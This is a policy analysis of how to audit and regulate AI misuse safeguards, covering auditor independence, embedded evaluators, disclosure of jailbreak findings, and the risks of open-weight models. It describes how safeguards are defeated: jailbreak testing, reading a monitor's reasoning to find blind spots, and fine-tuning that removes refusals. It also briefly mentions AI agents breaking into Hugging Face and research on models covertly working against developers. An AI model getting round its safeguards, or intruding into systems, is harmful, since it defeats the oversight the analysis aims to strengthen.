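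According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what its safeguards are intended to do, so Birch could pass this check too.

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors of AI developers rather than the developers. According to the legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of these auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling an audit of a developer's compliance with state law. People can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove the auditor from the register.

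Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the independence rules. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, accept an audit if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company within the past year. They must keep their reports for ten years. But registration mostly requires auditors to submit information, such as certifications and procedures, so it doesn't prove that they can break a safeguard.

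An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. In the final act, the ban on seeking or accepting such a job lasts only as long as the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a better-paid job there afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

California doesn't have a register of AI auditors yet. Governor Newsom's order of 18 September brought the work forward, with a deadline of 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Even once the register exists, AB 1405 won't require any developer to hire an auditor.

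### Government testers

A regulator that attacks the safeguards itself doesn't have to rely on anyone else's summary. The best-known government testers, at the UK AI Security Institute, have no legal power to demand access to a model, so they work by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute and OpenAI jointly tested safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's experts look for ways past the safeguards and report them privately, OpenAI fixes them, and the experts try again.

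The institute gets much more access than a customer would. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models trained not to refuse, and the reasoning of the automated monitor that looks for violations. With the models that don't refuse, testers can learn how much dangerous help the safeguards need to block. With the monitor's reasoning, they can see why it blocked one request and allowed another, so they find its blind spots faster. The time they take to break a safeguard is therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but an outsider would probably need longer.

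Cooperation leads to better repairs, but the developer can decline to cooperate. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. The institute could still test a released model through an ordinary account, but by then attackers could already use any weakness it found.

The AI Office can demand access, but it is short of staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

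Even a perfect attack test can't show how the company behaves when nobody is testing. A safeguard might hold for 100 hours of testing because of one engineer who has since left, and only someone inside the company would know.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators a place within his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop can see which tests the staff considered and dropped, and whether managers asked about the results before they set a release date. Bank regulators keep resident examiners in the largest banks for similar reasons, and Anthropic makes the same comparison. Nobody yet has a legal right to station evaluators permanently at an AI developer.

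Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on 15 October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk evaluators. They have no access to customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team separate even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

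OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Critics say the agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

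These evaluators may not help much with misuse safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and that METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of its type. Those are serious questions after the Hugging Face attack, but neither is about whether a customer can jailbreak the biological filter. A regulator shouldn't treat a developer's statement that it has embedded evaluators as evidence about a safeguard those evaluators never attacked.

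Six people can also read only a small part of what a large company produces. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. They could cope better if they chose a few decisions, such as a release, and followed each from first test to launch.

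Hungary wants the EU to have its own AI safety teams. Its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the plan at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Under the plan, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts could join a developer while it builds and tests a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the model if the team considered it dangerous. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary's October paper also asked for independent evaluators with security clearance.

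The plan was still an informal proposal in December. It would give public officials the access that METR has at Anthropic by invitation, and a power to intervene, which METR lacks. Placing six people at each of five developers would take 30 staff, which is most of the AI Office's current safety team. Most leading laboratories are outside Europe, so the EU would probably have to make access a condition of selling in the EU.

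### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to choose and pay their own private auditors, who measured pollution and reported to the environmental regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

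The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules. For those plants, they picked the auditors at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent teams then measured the same pollutants again at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

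Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors reported whatever number would let the plant pass.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than from choosing more honest auditors.

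The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a cut that size would move a plant from the middle of the ranking to about 42nd out of 100, with 1st the cleanest. The biggest polluters made the largest cuts, probably because they had the most to fear once the regulator saw the true numbers, since it could close a plant or have its electricity cut off.

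The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because plants got random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks together. It does show that choosing and paying your own auditor can ruin an audit system that looks fine on paper. Few AI arrangements avoid this:

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
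| Gujarat, new rules | A random draw | A common pool | Independent teams, for a random sample |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody routinely |
| AB 1405 | The developer | The developer | The state can investigate suspected violations |
| California expert panel, November 2026 | Possibly the state | Developers, with a surcharge on the fees | Not settled, but the state could revoke a licence |

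The consulting company Accenture is both an evaluator and a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that other evaluators wrote an open letter arguing against such ties. There is no sign that AI evaluators invent results as the Gujarat auditors did, and nonprofits such as METR have reputations to protect. But a METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

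The panel Newsom convened suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. It also proposed licensing auditors and, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), making independent testing mandatory from training to deployment. These are recommendations, and California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

Copying Gujarat exactly would be difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, but only a few groups can attack a biological safeguard, and a purely random draw might assign a cyber specialist to test one. A regulator could instead draw at random from the groups qualified in each field, charge every developer a fee, and pay the chosen groups the same rate whatever they find.

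Re-checking is harder too, because luck plays a large part in finding jailbreaks. If one team finds a jailbreak in 100 hours and another doesn't, neither has necessarily lied. A re-checker could replay the first team's saved attempts and grade the answers again. That would expose invented or badly graded results, but not an auditor who quietly avoided the best attacks. To catch such an auditor, a second team would have to attack a sample of the safeguards afresh. Over many audits, the regulator would notice if one auditor kept missing what others found.

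Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could impose penalties for bad results. Under California's SB 53, even an honest audit wouldn't stop Birch from releasing its model.

### How much can stay secret?

Publishing a full account of a jailbreak would help attackers, so developers have a good reason to keep some findings private. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell from a redacted page why the text was removed.

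Anthropic's compromise with METR is fairly generous. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, without revealing what they covered. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the two lower tiers of evaluators, the higher of which can also publish without approval.

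Organisations in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Extra caution about biology may be justified, because a leaked method could do the most harm there. But the requirement also lets Anthropic block publication of outside findings about the safeguards that many people worry about most.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo are more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes them at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, which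 would at least let readers know that a gap exists.

A public regulator could go further and read the full report itself. The evaluator would send it to officials and publish a summary giving the number of teams, the hours they spent, the access they had, whether they got through the safeguards and whether the developer has fixed the fault. Attackers couldn't learn the method from "One of five teams succeeded after 60 hours", but they could learn which model to try first. The evaluator should therefore publish the summary after the repair, or after a fixed period if the developer is slow. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days.

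The evaluator could also publish a hash of the full report on the day it finishes. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but a court or parliamentary committee that later obtains the report can use the hash to check that nobody has altered it since.

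## What can be required of models that anyone can download?

A law can require developers to assess, before they publish a model's weights, how much harm the model could help people do without its safeguards, and to keep the weights private if it could help too much. A target for jailbreak resistance achieves little for such a model, because anyone who downloads it can leave out or undo most of its safeguards.

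### A perfect score that means nothing

A developer like Alder runs its model on its own servers, so every request passes through its filter and its staff can close suspicious accounts. If Alder published the weights, people could run the model on their own machines. They could leave out the filter, which is a separate program, and they wouldn't need accounts, so Alder would have nothing to monitor. Refusal training comes with the weights, but further training can reverse it.

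OpenAI released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version with refusals scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it wouldn't answer. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy scored higher than human experts on the same questions.

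A regulator with a 100-hour target would have to decide which version of an open-weight model to test. If it tested only the published version, a model could pass even though anyone could remove its refusals. If it counted removing the refusals as a successful attack, nearly every open-weight model would fail, including harmless ones.

Filters and monitoring still work where a company runs an open-weight model for its customers, and a law could require that company to screen requests. Many people use open-weight models this way because the largest ones need expensive hardware. Screening would stop some casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop anyone who can run the model themselves, and the hardware barrier doesn't last. According to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, models that fit on consumer graphics chips match the best models from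 a year or less before.

### What the developer can still do after release

If someone reports a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can fix it for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, a fix reaches only the people who download the new version, and an attacker will keep using the old one.

Monitoring also gets much weaker. The EU's Code suggests some methods that would still work, such as watching public forums and software repositories and paying outsiders to report faults, but these don't show what someone is doing on a private computer. The Code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the steps a provider may have to take, but a provider of open weights can only take down its own download page.

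The duties to test before release and to decide whether to release at all still apply to downloadable models, and they matter more than for a closed model. Alder can switch off a closed model if it discovers after release that the model gives too much help with weapons, but it can't recall weights it has published.

Open release makes some checks easier. A regulator can download the model and test it without asking for access, and it can compare hashes to confirm that the published files are the ones the developer tested. But by the time the regulator finds a problem, other people have the files too.

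### What the Code says about publishing weights

The EU AI Act excuses providers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. The most capable open-weight models therefore fall under Article 55, just as the most capable closed ones do.

Measure 5.1 of the Code, which covers fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, directs providers to take their "release and distribution strategy" into account. The better reading is that a provider can't count on any safeguard that users can remove, because the safeguards have to keep the risk acceptable. A provider might argue instead that the wording sets a lower standard for open-weight models, because providers can't do much to protect them.

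In the invented scheme of capability tiers, the provider of a tier 1 model could publish the weights because the risk would be acceptable without safeguards. If a tier 2 model's risk is acceptable only because of its filter, the provider would have to show that something in the weights themselves keeps the risk acceptable before publishing them.

Samwald and colleagues also list staged access as an option, including holding back the weights at first. A provider could offer the model through its own servers for six months, watch how people try to misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Watching people use the model with filters on wouldn't show what they would do without them, but the delay would give defenders some time to prepare.

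The Code requires providers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption is logical, but it means that when one company publishes a very capable model, every company with a weaker closed model can stop following the Code's rules on theft.

### Four requirements that could still work

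| Requirement | Kind of rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model's dangerous abilities below a ceiling | Outcome | Nobody knows exactly where to set the ceiling |
| Remove hazardous material from the training data | Prescribed method | A developer can filter badly and still comply |
| Make the model resist tampering up to a stated cost | Outcome | Tampering may get cheaper after release |
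| Test the most dangerous version an attacker could make | Process | The developer may test too gently or ignore the result |

The formula for expected harm shows how low the ceiling might have to be. With 200 serious attempts a year and a limit of 0.1 extra attacks, a closed model that lets 10% of attackers through could raise those attackers' chance of success by at most 0.5 percentage points. For an open-weight model whose safeguards everyone can get past, the maximum would be 0.05 points.

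A ceiling on dangerous capabilities requires a worst-case test, because the regulator has to know what the model can do after someone has tried to make it dangerous. Developers can use data filtering and tamper resistance to stay below the ceiling.

### A model that never learned the biology

Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard because most methods only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start.

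The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A keyword list flagged any document with at least two terms linked to dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a classifier to put harmless flagged documents back in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

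The researchers tested what the models knew with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they also used stricter versions. One version didn't let models compare the possible answers, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it did undo the safeguards added after training, so a user could remove those by accident.

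O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens isn't a lot. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or around $140 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour. Good training material is harder to get. The documents and questions the researchers used had cost an earlier team more than $200,000 to produce, and material that would teach someone to make a real weapon might cost more. A tampering target in law should therefore specify the attacker's data and computing budget.

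A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers gave it one. They point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may not add much. But a novice might need the model to explain it. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes such text, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood the researchers' combined attacks.

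Filtering was probably also easier in the study than it would be in practice. The researchers drew the filter's keywords from the same collection of documents they later used for the attacks, and the test questions covered the same topics. A developer trying to block real weapons knowledge would have a much less exact idea of what to remove. The study also provides little evidence on whether a large modern model could work out the missing facts from its other scientific knowledge.

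OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is a reason not to prescribe a method in law. The company roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data hadn't been reduced this way. The comparison is between two different models, so it isn't a clean experiment, but half of a large dataset may still contain nearly all of its important facts. A law requiring developers to filter training data would have treated OpenAI's halving and O'Brien and colleagues' much stricter filter as equally good, whereas a law limiting the model's knowledge after an attack would have distinguished between them.

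Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. It may work less well against cyberattacks than against biological misuse, because much of the skill involved in cyberattacks is ordinary programming, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

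### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as it could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The Code lacks this kind of description for people who attack safeguards.

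For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on specialist data and gave it a web browser. This version did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four internal tests and one point better on the fourth. In four tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, which hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

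OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its label for a model that could, for instance, meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most biology tests. It then released gpt-oss.

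This is good practice, and a law could require it. But OpenAI defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision. It didn't give rival models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous those models could be and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. It also didn't try to restore the biology text it had held back, which a determined attacker might do. An outside team with the same budget might get a different result, and a regulator should want to see that result before the model is released, because nobody can reverse the release.

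Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little.

OpenAI's cyber results were soon out of date. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested newer open-weight models for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The best of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed about 11 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and OpenAI used different simulations, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model that can't get started is clearly less worrying than one that completes a third of the attack. AISI did no special training to bring out the model's abilities, so an attacker could probably get further.

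A worst-case test therefore needs a margin for later progress. Suppose a developer shows that making its model dangerous would cost $1 million. If the cost halves every two years, it will be $250,000 four years after release, and the developer can do nothing about it.

### Who answers for an altered copy?

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, anyone who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with their own duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

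Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than the Commission's threshold, which is about a third of the amount used in the original training. In O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, the further training used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Computing power rises roughly in line with the amount of text, so an attacker could do about 600 times as much further training before reaching the threshold.

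The threshold sensibly exempts a small firm that adapts a model to answer questions about insurance from writing a full Model Report. But it also exempts someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result online, where later attackers can use it without doing that work themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have such "uncensored" versions.

This leaves the original provider as the main party a regulator can hold responsible. Under the Code, providers should consider how easily attackers could remove a model's guardrails when identifying the model's risks. A provider that published a dangerous model couldn't reasonably claim that it never expected anyone to remove the guardrails.

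### How many months do closed safeguards buy?

A closed model's filter doesn't stop an attacker who can download an equally useful model. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough measure of how long a closed model's safeguards matter.

| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
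| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and on the longer simulated attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI's figures suggest that the gap in cyber has narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's don't show the same trend for general ability. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, which is as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so a few months can still be a big difference. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 much less capable in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

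In the earlier example, 200 attackers would cause one extra attack a year with an unprotected model and 0.1 with a safeguard that stops 90% of them. The safeguard prevents 0.3 attacks if an equally useful open model appears after four months, and about 0.5 if it appears after seven. Attackers can then switch to it, and the price won't deter them. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models could reliably solve cost about $6 each with the open GLM-5.2 and $15 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, though the cost of GLM-5.2 may vary depending on who hosts it.

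Safeguards on closed models are still useful, because by the time open models catch up, the developer will probably have a newer model with more dangerous abilities to protect. The delay also gives defenders time to act. A software company can use the best closed models to find and fix its weaknesses before attackers get a similar model without safeguards. But a few months would rarely be enough to develop a vaccine, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields.

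The gap between closed and open models may also change, so AISI's estimate of the past gap doesn't show how soon an open model will match Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. In April 2026 these two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

### A ban in practice?

If a developer can't make a very capable model safe without filters, a strict ceiling amounts to a ban on publishing it. That would mean losing real benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company, and the supplier can't change or withdraw the model later. Smaller firms can build products on these models instead of depending on a few large developers. Safety researchers also need them. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering.

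Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The company's business depends on sharing open models, but its experience is still a useful example of their use in defense.

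Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks Delangue's argument is overstated. He says that criminals can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't, and that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". An Epoch AI report from October 2026 supports his point about speed. GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, for about $1,000 each.

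Exempting open-weight models would avoid the drawbacks of a ban, but attackers would know which models to choose. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly has this gap because it covers certain closed models but so far no open ones.

A ceiling in Europe or the United States also wouldn't stop releases elsewhere. Z.ai and DeepSeek, for example, are both Chinese. The EU can impose duties on companies that offer models in its market, but it can't stop people from copying a file that is already online. Western researchers and small firms could lose access to the best domestic open models while attackers download foreign ones.

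That is a good argument against a low ceiling, but a weaker one against any ceiling. If a leading American developer published its newest model, the lag of several months would disappear. A narrow rule could prevent that by requiring developers to withhold the weights of any model that crosses a high threshold for biological or cyber attacks in an independent worst-case test. Developers could still publish models below the threshold, and a developer that had filtered out the dangerous biology could use the same test to show that its model is safe enough to release.
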